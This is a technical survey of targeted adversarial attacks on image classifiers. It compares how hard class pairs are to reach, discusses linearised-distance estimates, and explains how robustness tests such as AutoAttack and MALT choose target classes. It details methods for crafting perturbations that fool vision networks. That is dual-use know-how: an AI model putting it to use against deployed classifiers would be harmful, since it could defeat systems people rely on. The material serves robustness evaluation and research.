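Papernot and colleagues grouped their 90,000 attacks on MNIST test images by source and target class. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Successful attacks changed more pixels for pairs with low success rates, and the target 1 had both the lowest success rate and the most pixels changed.

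The attack thus changes 1s and 7s into other digits easily but has difficulty changing other digits into 1s and 7s, while the opposite is true of 0s and 8s. This pattern is consistent with the attack only being able to brighten pixels, since a 1 or a 7 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0 or an 8. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classifies a completely black image as a 1 and a completely white one as an 8, so at least on that network, adding enough white moves an image away from class 1 and towards class 8.

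Attacks that can also darken pixels may produce a different ranking. Carlini and Wagner inspected their attacks on one image of each digit and found the change from 7 to 6 the most visible. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) tested two attacks on 1,000 digits and recorded which target needed the smallest change. For images of a 3, the easiest target was 5 in 57% of cases with the first attack and 48% with the second. For images of a 1, the easiest targets with the first attack were most often 3 and 7, which usually need extra ink. No target was clearly easiest with the second attack, and the paper notes that there is no obvious way to turn a 1 into another digit by removing ink.

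Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during their attacks. On hard source-target pairs, JSMA had to change more pixels before the image left the source class, but it then needed about as many further pixels to reach the target as on easy pairs. They link the extra pixels to the network being more confident about some source classes than others. That can explain why some digits are hard starting points, but not why the same image is harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8, because the network's initial confidence in the source class is the same in both cases.

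### The hardness measure

Papernot and colleagues combined success rate and distortion into a single number for each class pair, which they called hardness. For source class s and target class t, it is the average distortion ε integrated over the success rate τ:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

To estimate it, they ran the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, making 9,000 attempts at each. Every limit gives one success rate and one average distortion. For each step from one limit to the next, they multiplied the increase in the success rate by the mean of the two distortions, and then added the products.

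The measure has a weakness when a pair never reaches a high success rate. Suppose two class pairs give these results at three of the limits:

| Limit | Pair A: success | Pair A: pixels changed | Pair B: success | Pair B: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 5.1% | 60% | 3% | 15% | 3% |
| 12.8% | 100% | 5% | 30% | 7% |

Pair A has a hardness of 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6, and pair B has a hardness of 0.1 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 0.95. B scores as much easier, even though it fails 70% of the time and requires changing more pixels when it succeeds. This happens because the sum stops at the pair's highest success rate, so the remaining failures add nothing. Counting each failure as if it had used the full 12.8% would add 0.7 × 12.8, or about 9.0, and raise B's hardness to 9.9.

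This probably made little difference on MNIST, where most attacks succeed well below the highest limit. Papernot and colleagues note that the hardness values follow a pattern similar to the average distortions. They consider hardness more accurate because it uses several limits, but that holds only when the pairs have similar final success rates. On a dataset with many failed attacks, hardness could misrank the pairs.

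### Class pairs when only one pixel may change

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change only one pixel, but to any colour. The attack starts with 300 to 400 candidate changes, repeatedly combines them into new ones and keeps those that give the target class a higher probability, so it doesn't need derivatives.

They tested three networks on 300 CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn for every image. The last column counts an image if at least one of its nine attacks worked.

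| | Attempts that reached their target | Images with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 3.56% | 22.67% |
| Network in Network | 4.93% | 32.00% |
| VGG16 | 6.00% | 30.33% |

An attacker who accepts any wrong class is therefore 5 to 6.5 times as likely to succeed as one with a fixed target. For images where the attack succeeded with at least one target class, it succeeded with 1.4 to 1.8 on average.

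Allowing more pixels to change narrows the gap between the success rate across all targeted attempts and the share of images on which at least one target succeeds. On a noisier version of CIFAR-10, changing one pixel gave rates of 19.82% and 68.71% against the all-convolutional network. Changing three pixels gave 40.57% and 86.53%. These rates may be somewhat too high because the tests included images that the network had already misclassified.

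Some class pairs were much easier than others. On the noisier images, the attack could often turn a cat into a dog but hardly ever into an automobile. Most pairs were about equally easy in both directions, unlike on MNIST with an attack that only brightens pixels. There were exceptions. In the original CIFAR-10 images, for example, ships often became airplanes, but airplanes rarely became ships. On the noisier images, the exceptions differed between networks, so they don't seem to be a fixed property of the classes.

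The original images provide little data on individual class pairs. Of the 2,700 targeted attempts on each network, between 96 and 162 succeeded, so the average pair had only one or two successes. The noisier images produced about 770 to 1,040 successes per network, which makes the result for cats and dogs more reliable.

### Next label compared with least-likely

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset with two kinds of target, the next label and the least-likely class. The average perturbation sizes appear to cover only successful attacks.

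| | Next label: success | Next label: size | Least-likely: success | Least-likely: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA | 71% | 4.7% of pixels | 48% | 5.3% of pixels |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 100% | 7.9% of pixels | 98% | 9.8% of pixels |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 99% | 2.866 | 100% | 3.218 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 0.288 | 100% | 0.358 |
| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 90% | 0.666 | 97% | 1.027 |

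The least-likely class took a larger change than the next label in every row. For the L2 attack, the increase was 12% on MNIST, 24% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet. But the next label may not be a typical target. On MNIST, next-label attacks include changing 0 to 1 and 6 to 7, and both 1 and 7 were hard targets for JSMA in Papernot and colleagues' experiment.

The average perturbation size can understate how much harder a target is if failed attacks are excluded. With JSMA on MNIST, switching to the least-likely class lowered the success rate by about a third, from 71% to 48%, but raised the average number of changed pixels by only about 13%.

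On ImageNet, the L2 attack succeeded more often with the least-likely class, though by only seven images out of 100, even though that class required a larger change. The attack doesn't limit the size of the change, and Carlini and Wagner reached every target on their own ImageNet network, so the failures probably come from the search settings rather than the distance to the class.

### Evidence on newer networks

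Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks designed before 2018. Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 measure how far ordinary photographs are from individual target classes in newer designs such as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches.

Recent tests often use target classes only to help achieve another goal. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) looks for the smallest change that causes any error. It uses a target class to guide the search and accepts any wrong class that results.

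*SPOOF* (2025) covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and includes a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which was the easiest network to fool in almost all tests. After 13,700 queries, the median confidence in the target class was 95%. But the attack creates unrecognisable patterns instead of altering photographs, so its results don't show how far a target is from a source class.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also found large differences between targets on CIFAR-100. On one network, the success rate was 95.3% for bicycle and 14.6% for road, though the perturbations were built on a different model.

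*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) examines whether an attack with a fixed target needs a much larger perturbation than an untargeted attack. It defines the risk of a targeted attack at three levels: for one class pair, for one target averaged over all source classes, and for all pairs. Each class gets equal weight, so common classes don't dominate the averages. For results like those on MNIST, the average for each target would show that 1 is hard to reach, but the average over all pairs would hide this.

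## Can one tell in advance which target classes are within reach?

The surest way to find out how far a class is from an image is to run a targeted attack, but doing this for every other ImageNet class takes 999 attacks per image. One can estimate the distance with less computation from the logits and their derivatives at the unaltered image.

### The linearised distance

Suppose the classifier is exactly linear near the image, so that the Jacobian's derivatives stay the same as the pixels change. Write s for the source class, t for the target class, and w for the target's row of the Jacobian minus the source's row. A change δ brings the target level with the source when

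w·δ = Z_s − Z_t

where w·δ means multiplying each entry of w by the change to that pixel and adding the results. The smallest δ depends on how much of the logit gap a perturbation of size 1 can close. This maximum is the dual norm of w, which gives:

linearised distance to t = (Z_s − Z_t) / (dual norm of w)

For L2, the most efficient change alters each pixel in proportion to its entry in w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. For L∞, every pixel can change by up to the same amount, so the best change alters each one by the full amount in whichever direction helps. The dual norm is then the L1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

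A class with a lower logit can be nearer than one with a higher logit. If class A's logit is 2 below the source's and its dual norm is 1, its distance is 2/1 = 2. If class B's logit is 3 below and its dual norm is 3, its distance is only 3/3 = 1. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, compare the gap to how far the attack must travel and the norm to its speed.

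In the cat photograph from the first section, dog is nearer than fox by both measures.

| | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap from cat | 2 | 3 |
| w | (0.5, 5, −3, 0) | (−1, 4.5, −1.5, 0) |
| L2 norm of w | 5.85 | 4.85 |
| Linearised L2 distance | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| L1 norm of w | 8.5 | 7 |
| Linearised L∞ distance | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The nearer class in L2 distance can also be the farther one in L∞ distance. Suppose two classes trail the source by 5. For one, w has a single non-zero entry of 10, so both distances are 0.5. For the other, w has 100 entries of 0.5, so the L2 distance is 1 but the L∞ distance is 0.1.

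A similar estimate is possible for the number of changed pixels (L0), although L0 has no dual norm. One can multiply each entry of w by how far that pixel can still move in the helpful direction, and count how many of the largest products are needed to close the gap. In the cat photograph, fully brightening pixel 2 gives 2.5, which is enough to reach dog, while reaching fox takes at least two pixels.

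### DeepFool and the limits of linearity

The attack in *DeepFool* uses this formula to compute the linearised distance to every other class, moves the image to the nearest boundary, and repeats both steps from there until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The same method works for L∞ with the L1 norm in the formula.

DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those from the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. On an MNIST network, they averaged 20% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 25%, and took 0.11 seconds to compute instead of more than 4. Repeated linear estimates are therefore a good guide to the nearest boundary. But a prediction depends on the first estimate, and these results don't show how accurate that was. DeepFool is also greedy, so it may miss the smallest perturbation.

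Papernot and colleagues note in their documentation of the cleverhans library that DeepFool can't be aimed at a chosen class. But DeepFool's distance formula gives a value for every class.

Melamed and colleagues, whose MALT attack uses this distance to choose targets, also tested how close networks are to linear. On networks trained to resist attacks, the derivatives changed little when the image moved in a random direction, but more when it moved in the direction an attack would take. The average change was nearly the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet inputs were almost 50 times as large. They take this as support for "almost linearity", but the change did not shrink towards zero as inputs grew, which their definition requires.

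They also noticed that the logits looked less linear on an image that was hard to attack, and they suspect this is generally true. If so, the linearised distance is least reliable for hard-to-attack images, which are the ones where a prediction would be most useful.

### When a third class gets in the way

Even on an exactly linear classifier, the formula can underestimate the distance to a target class, because it compares the target only with the source class. This doesn't affect the nearest class, since an image that has just reached that boundary hasn't moved far enough to cross any other. For a target farther away, a third class may already score higher than both the source and the target by the time the image reaches the boundary between them.

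This happens with fox in the cat photograph. Ignoring the limits on brightness, the smallest change that gives fox and cat equal logits has an L2 size of 0.62 and puts both at 1.83. But it also raises the dog logit to 3.21, so the classifier outputs "dog". Making fox the highest of the three would take a change of size 0.91.

With the limits on brightness, fox is out of reach. It must gain 3 on cat and 1 on dog, a total of 4. Each unit of darkening in pixel 1 adds 2.5 to this total and each unit of brightening in pixel 2 adds 4, while pixels 3 and 4 add nothing. Pixel 1 can darken by only 0.2 and pixel 2 can brighten by only 0.5, so the total can't exceed 2.5. The linearised distance of 0.62 doesn't show that fox is out of reach.

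Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, provide indirect evidence of how often a third class interferes on real networks. They try to recover the original label of an attacked image by attacking it again, without a target, until its label changes. They take the new label as their guess, which is right if the second attack crosses back into the source class.

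They tested this on attacks targeting the classes ranked second to fifth on the unaltered image, with 1,000 successfully attacked images per setting. The table shows how often a one-step second attack recovered the original label.

| First attack | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
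| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, one-step attack | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it usually leaves the image just inside the target's region. If a small further change brings back the original label, the source and target regions probably meet near that point. The original label came back for most images even when the target ranked fifth. The share of images that ended up in a third class grew as the target's rank fell, as one would expect if other classes more often lie between the source and lower-ranked targets.

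An attack can fail even when the two regions touch. Morimoto and colleagues point out that the second attack can also move in the wrong direction and miss a source region right next to the target's. They illustrate each case with one CIFAR-10 image on a two-dimensional map of the classes, but such maps distort distances, so they can't show whether two regions meet. The one-step attack does much worse because it often moves the image far past the boundary.

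### The adversarial distance of 2015

Papernot and colleagues had a different way of predicting difficulty, based on JSMA's own score. They defined the adversarial distance from an image to a target class as:

adversarial distance = 1 − (pixels with a score above zero) / (all pixels)

The scores come from the attack's first round. A value near 1 means that very few pixels both raise the target class and lower the other classes in total, so the target class should be hard to reach.

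In the cat photograph, only pixel 2 has a positive score for brightening when the target is dog, so the adversarial distance is 0.75. It is also 0.75 for fox, even though fox is much farther away. In their experiment, Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels instead, which separates the two classes here. Two of the six pairs have a positive score for dog and one does for fox, so the distances are 0.67 and 0.83.

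The measure's main problem is that it ignores how large the scores are, even when it counts pairs. If every derivative were ten times larger, the attack could close the same logit gap with a tenth of the change, but the adversarial distance would stay the same. The measure also ignores the size of the logit gap, so an image that the network almost classifies as a dog gets the same value as one that it confidently classifies as a cat, provided the signs of the derivatives match.

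There is little evidence to support the measure. Papernot and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 images for each class pair and displayed the results as a grid of shaded squares, next to a similar grid of their hardness measure. They judged the formula "empirically well-founded" because the grids looked alike, but didn't report a correlation. They also wanted to use the measure to find vulnerable individual images, but comparing averages for class pairs can't show whether it works for that.

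"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" proposed measuring a network's robustness by the smallest adversarial distance over many images and targets. But this distance depends on how many pixel pairs have a positive saliency score, and ignores how large the scores are. A network with a few very large derivatives would therefore get the same rating as one where those derivatives were close to zero. The measure may be more useful for predicting when JSMA will get stuck, since the attack stops once no pair has a positive score.

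### Target rank

The simplest predictor of whether a target class is within reach is its logit rank on the unaltered image, which requires no derivatives. All targets share the same source class, so ranking them by logit is the same as ranking them by logit gap. The linearised distance gives the same order if the dual norms are similar. Rank can mislead when some classes have much larger derivatives than others.

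On average, lower-ranked targets need larger changes. In Morimoto and colleagues' experiment, counting only successful attacks, the average L2 size of the change rose with each step down the ranking, from the second-ranked target to the fifth.

| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.161 | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.268 |
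| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 2.71 | 3.01 | 3.32 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, JSMA | 1.34 | 1.62 | 1.74 | 1.81 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack had to change the image 66% more to reach the fifth-ranked class than the second-ranked class on CIFAR-10, but only 26% more on ImageNet. Fifth is a relatively higher rank on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has 10.

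Untargeted attacks also tend to end in high-ranked classes. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) used an untargeted one-step attack on photographs of scenes in 365 classes. At least 58% of the resulting labels were among the classes ranked second to fifth, compared with about 1% expected from a random choice among the wrong classes.

Even if the trend holds on average, the highest-ranked wrong class may not be the nearest for a particular image. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs for which attacks targeting the nine highest-ranked wrong classes failed, while attacks targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd succeeded. They picked these examples to make the point, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

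### Confidence in the source class

When a network is very confident about an image, the source class's logit is far above all the others. High confidence can therefore make an image hard to attack, as Papernot and colleagues suggested, but we can't use it to rank the target classes by difficulty.

The source logit can, however, change how useful rank is. If it rises by 4 in the example with classes A and B and the derivatives stay the same, the gaps grow from 2 and 3 to 6 and 7. Class A's gap goes from two-thirds of B's to six-sevenths, so differences in the derivatives matter more.

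Confidence is also a misleading way to compare networks. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 makes it far more confident without moving any class boundary. The linearised distance doesn't change either, because the gap and the dual norm both grow a hundredfold. The defensive distillation results on MNIST are consistent with this.

### Similarity between classes

The easiest target might be a class similar to the image's own, such as dog for an image of a cat. If so, one could predict difficulty once for each class pair instead of for each image.

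*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this idea. They connected each image to its nearest neighbours, then counted the steps between neighbours needed to get from one class to another. Of the four distance measures they compared, this one best predicted which wrong classes an untargeted one-step attack would produce. Their notation suggests that they measured distances between pixel values, which would make this a crude measure of visual similarity.

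They then used the measure to list the four classes most likely to appear as errors. Accuracy was 55.3% on MNIST, 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST, and 99.9% and 94.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Four classes chosen at random from ten would be right about 40% of the time, so the MNIST result isn't much better than guessing.

The high accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have a simpler explanation than similarity between classes. Pan and colleagues found that errors on these networks became less varied as the perturbation grew. If most errors fell into a few classes whatever the source class, a list of those classes would score well even if similarity had no effect. They compared their accuracy only with that of methods for detecting altered images, which is a different task. A list of the most common errors would have been a better comparison.

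Pan and colleagues also claim that an attack can't reach a class beyond a "forbidden distance". Their proof assumes this in its definitions, and their experiment shows only that the average distance travelled stayed below the limit. Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached every target on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the claim can't apply to targeted attacks in general.

Similarity between classes also can't explain why some pairs are easy to attack in one direction and hard in the other, because it is the same in both directions. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, for example, 8 was an easy target and 1 was a hard one.

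### Does choosing a target cost less in larger images?

A class might also be easier to reach if the classifier assigns it a large share of all possible images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* uses this share to limit how much larger a perturbation must be to reach a chosen class than to cause any misclassification. It concludes that this difference becomes negligible, relative to the untargeted perturbation, as images get larger.

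In this argument, every possible image is a point in a cube with one dimension for each input number. The classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each class. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small. If a region fills at least half the cube, the share of the cube more than an L2 distance ε away from it is at most e^(−πε²). This bound is about 4% for a distance of 1 and less than 4 in a million for a distance of 2. By comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 111 apart for 64×64 colour images.

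This is enough for untargeted attacks, because the region outside the source class usually fills more than half the cube. A single target class usually fills less, so the proof adds an extra distance:

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V) / π)

Here each class fills at least a fraction V of the cube. The extra distance is 0.86 if V is a tenth, 1.48 if it is a thousandth and 2.10 if it is a millionth, so even very small regions add little distance.

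According to the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − U × e^(−πε²), an image from the source class either already gets the target label or would get it after a change of about ε + ε₀. Here U is the highest density of the source class's images in the cube.

The paper measures perturbations by their mean squared change, which is ε² divided by the number of inputs. If this mean stays fixed as images get larger, ε grows but ε₀ doesn't. For example, with 15 classes of equal share and an untargeted mean squared change of 0.0001, choosing a target multiplies the limit on the mean squared change by about 3.4 for 64×64 colour images, but by only 1.3 for 400×400 ones.

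#### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem requires the images of each class to be spread fairly evenly through the cube, so that U stays bounded. The paper's measurements contradict this. For photographs of vegetable seeds, a box containing all the images of a class had a volume of about e^(−0.8n) at 32×32 pixels and about e^(−2.9n) at 96×96, where n is the number of inputs. These estimates are rough because calculating them required many altered copies of each photograph, but they imply that U is enormous.

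With a value of 0.8, the guarantee is uninformative unless the mean squared change exceeds about 0.25, equivalent to changing every pixel by half its range. The perturbations that worked in the experiments had mean squared changes thousands of times smaller.

The assumption about V is also doubtful. The paper argues that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial share of the cube. But if real images fill almost none of it, a classifier could label them all correctly and still assign nearly the whole cube to one class. The paper doesn't measure these shares, so it provides no direct evidence that classes with larger regions are easier to reach. And because the theorem uses the same V for every class, it can't predict which targets are hard.

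#### What the experiments found

The experiments used three image sets, each at four resolutions: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seeds), Food-30 (30 kinds of food), and ResynthDB (images from 10 AI image generators, classified by generator). For each set and resolution, the researchers took the network that had best withstood untargeted attacks and measured the change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed.

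The table shows how many times larger this change was with a fixed target. The paper gives ratios of mean squared changes, so the table lists their square roots to make them comparable with the L2 results in the previous section.

| | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Food-30, average target | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
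| ResynthDB, average target | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

The ratio fell overall on VegSeed and Food-30, as the theory predicts, but on ResynthDB it ended slightly higher than it started. The researchers attribute this to numerical errors with very small perturbations. A change of network could also be responsible, since the most robust ResynthDB network had a different design at 400×400 than at the lower resolutions. They also tuned the step size for untargeted attacks but kept it fixed for targeted ones, which may have made all the ratios too high.

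The paper also reports that the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank on all three sets. This is true of the mean squared change, which averages over more pixels in larger images. In L2 distance, the extra change for an average target nearly doubled on Food-30, from about 1.7 at 64×64 to 3.2 at 400×400, grew on ResynthDB, and fell only on VegSeed.

Comparing different datasets gives the opposite trend. In Carlini and Wagner's L2 results, a random target took 1.3 times as much change as the easiest target on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 times on ImageNet, even though the images get larger in that order. This doesn't contradict the theory, which keeps the classes fixed while the resolution changes. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as either of the other two, including many that closely resemble each other, so its easiest target is likely to be unusually close.

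## Which target classes should a robustness test try?

A robustness test usually counts any wrong label as an error, but the tester can still use targeted attacks, because attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the best result amounts to an untargeted attack. Many tests limit how much an attack can change the image. The tester then runs one attack per target class within that limit, and the image counts as robust only if every attack fails. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack lowers it.

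The tester has an easier task than an attacker who needs a particular class, because any wrong class counts as an error. The tester uses the target class only to give the search a direction. In the previous section, the smallest change that made the scores for fox and cat equal led the classifier to output "dog". The tester can count that as an error, even though an attacker who needs "fox" has failed at that point.

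### Why a fixed target can help the search

Many of these tests use projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps that raise a loss, and after each step it moves the image back within the size limit if necessary. It usually starts from a random point within the limit and restarts several times. In an untargeted attack, the loss can be the highest wrong logit minus the correct class's logit, so the wrong class that the attack pushes the image toward can change between steps.

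Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, point out that such an attack can aim for a class it can't reach. The numbers below illustrate their argument for a one-pixel image and two wrong classes, A and B. The attacker can brighten or darken the pixel by up to 1.

| Change to the pixel | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's logit minus the correct class's | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
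| B's logit minus the correct class's | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

The attacker can make the classifier output B but not A, and only by darkening the pixel almost completely. If PGD starts with a brighter pixel, A scores higher than B, so the attack brightens the pixel further and stops 0.2 short of an error. If it starts with a darker pixel, it succeeds. One random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. An attack that targets A in one run and B in the next always succeeds, because the run for B darkens the pixel wherever it starts.

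In Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack, each run of PGD raises one target's logit relative to the correct class's, and the next run takes the next target. They prove that if the network is exactly linear within the size limit, one run per wrong class always finds the best possible change. The difference between two logits is then a linear function of the pixels, so PGD can't get stuck at a lower peak. The highest value over all the runs is the largest lead that any wrong class can gain over the correct one.

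In a simulation of a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes, untargeted PGD with two starts found an error 96.16% of the time when one was possible. This fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. Robust networks should have few reachable classes, so untargeted PGD is more likely to miss an error on them than on other networks.

Real networks aren't exactly linear, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Gowal and colleagues compared PGD and MultiTargeted on networks trained to resist attacks, giving each attack the same total number of steps. They tuned PGD's settings for each network but kept MultiTargeted's fixed.

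| | L∞ limit | Robust accuracy, untargeted PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, first network | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted was stronger on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point and slightly weaker on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to the MNIST network being far from linear near its images, which made varying the starting point more helpful than varying the target. On a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear, MultiTargeted did better than PGD with the same number of steps.

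On CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD soon stopped improving with extra restarts. MultiTargeted with one start per target class beat PGD with hundreds of starts, as would be expected if PGD kept moving toward classes it could not reach.

### Nine targets out of 999

Trying every wrong class is practical with ten classes but not with a thousand. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, typically takes 100 steps per target. Each step needs a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass. An ImageNet photograph that withstands attacks toward all 999 wrong classes therefore needs 199,800 passes, compared with 1,800 for nine wrong classes. A test set of 5,000 such photographs needs about a billion passes instead of nine million.

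*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Its two targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and fewer than 1% on ImageNet.

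Melamed and colleagues counted the passes that AutoAttack needs for an image that withstands all four attacks.

| Attack | Targets | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual training loss | None | 200 |
| APGD with a loss based on logit differences | Nine | 1,800 |
| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error | Nine | 2,727 |
| Square Attack, a random search without derivatives | None | 5,000 |

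The loss in the second row is the target's logit minus the correct class's logit, divided by another difference between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so very large logits like those of distilled networks can't weaken the attack in the same way.

FAB uses targets partly to save computation. Like DeepFool, its untargeted version needs the derivatives of every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory for a network with many classes. The targeted version only needs the boundary between the correct class and the target.

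Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of APGD and FAB on networks with published defences. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for APGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. For APGD, the reduction was usually between one and seven percentage points, but exceeded 11 on three CIFAR-10 networks. The largest drop was from 48.41% to 35.93%. On an ImageNet network with an L∞ limit of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 27.7%.

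The targeted attacks had an advantage in this comparison because they got nine runs per image and the untargeted ones got five. The extra runs probably can't explain the largest drops, because Gowal and colleagues found that restarts added little on CIFAR-10 even with equal numbers of steps. On MNIST, the untargeted version of both attacks was stronger in most cases, which is again consistent with Gowal and colleagues' results.

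### How many targets are enough?

Testing most images may take fewer than nine targets. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) rank the wrong classes by their probability on the unaltered image. They attack only the first few, starting with the most probable and stopping as soon as an attack succeeds. For each target, the attack reduces the gap between the correct class's logit and the target's, using APGD's rule for adjusting the step size.

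They compared this selection with attacks on every wrong class. SVHN, the third dataset in the table, contains photographs of house numbers in ten classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets: share of the all-target result | 99.13% | 99.49% | 98.78% |
| Five targets: share of the all-target result | 99.78% | 99.82% | 99.67% |
| Three targets: share of the time | 33.58% | 3.11% | 33.33% |
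| Three targets, stopping at the first success: share of the time | 23.64% | 1.49% | 22.22% |

The reduction is largest on CIFAR-100, where a test tries three target classes instead of 99. The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that if an attack can reach any target class from an image, it can nearly always reach a high-scoring one.

The small shortfall still matters when defences differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, robust accuracy under the attack was 46.69% with three targets and 46.21% with nine. Increasing the steps from 20 to 100 with nine targets lowered it to 46.12%, so most of the improvement came from the extra targets.

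Gao and colleagues say that their attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time, but what they call AutoAttack uses the untargeted versions of APGD and FAB. Their "Targeted AutoAttack" is closer to the version that Croce and Hein recommend, and it reduced robust accuracy to 46.12%. The three-target attack took about 2% as long as Targeted AutoAttack but left robust accuracy 0.57 points higher. The longer nine-target attack also reduced robust accuracy to 46.12%.

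They also found that dividing the logit gap, as AutoAttack does, weakened the attack. With 20 steps of PGD on one CIFAR-10 network, the attack caused errors on 5,219 of 10,000 test images using the plain gap and on 5,078 using AutoAttack's targeted loss. Only two of the images misclassified with AutoAttack's loss were classified correctly with the plain gap. But Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack's loss for a wider range of networks. In their untargeted tests on 43 networks, a loss using the plain gap was up to 21 percentage points worse than AutoAttack's and never more than 5 points better. The plain gap may suit an ordinary robust network, but it is riskier for an unfamiliar defence.

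### Choosing the nine by distance instead of score

The highest-scoring classes aren't always the nearest, so Melamed and colleagues rank them by linearised distance instead. Their attack, MALT (2024), works as follows:

1. Compute the logits for the unaltered image and take the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes.
2. For each of these classes, compute how fast the gap between its logit and the source class's changes with each pixel.
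3. Divide the logit gap by the norm of these derivatives to get the linearised distance.
4. Run APGD on the nine nearest classes in order, and stop at the first success.

The ranking adds about 100 backward passes per image. MALT computes it only once, at the unaltered image, so the order is reliable only if the derivatives stay roughly the same on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues call this assumption "mesoscopic almost linearity", where "mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. Their proof covers only two-layer networks trained on images that lie in a flat, lower-dimensional part of the input space, and only changes at right angles to that part.

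They also derive the formula for L2 distance but test the attack under L∞ limits, where the order of the classes can differ.

MALT's advantage is clearest in the two ImageNet photographs from the previous section, where the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score. AutoAttack failed on both, even with its untargeted attacks. Such cases were rare when Melamed and colleagues compared the two attacks on nine networks from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attacks.

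| | CIFAR-100, four networks | ImageNet, five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with AutoAttack | 36.88% to 42.67% | 56.52% to 59.90% |
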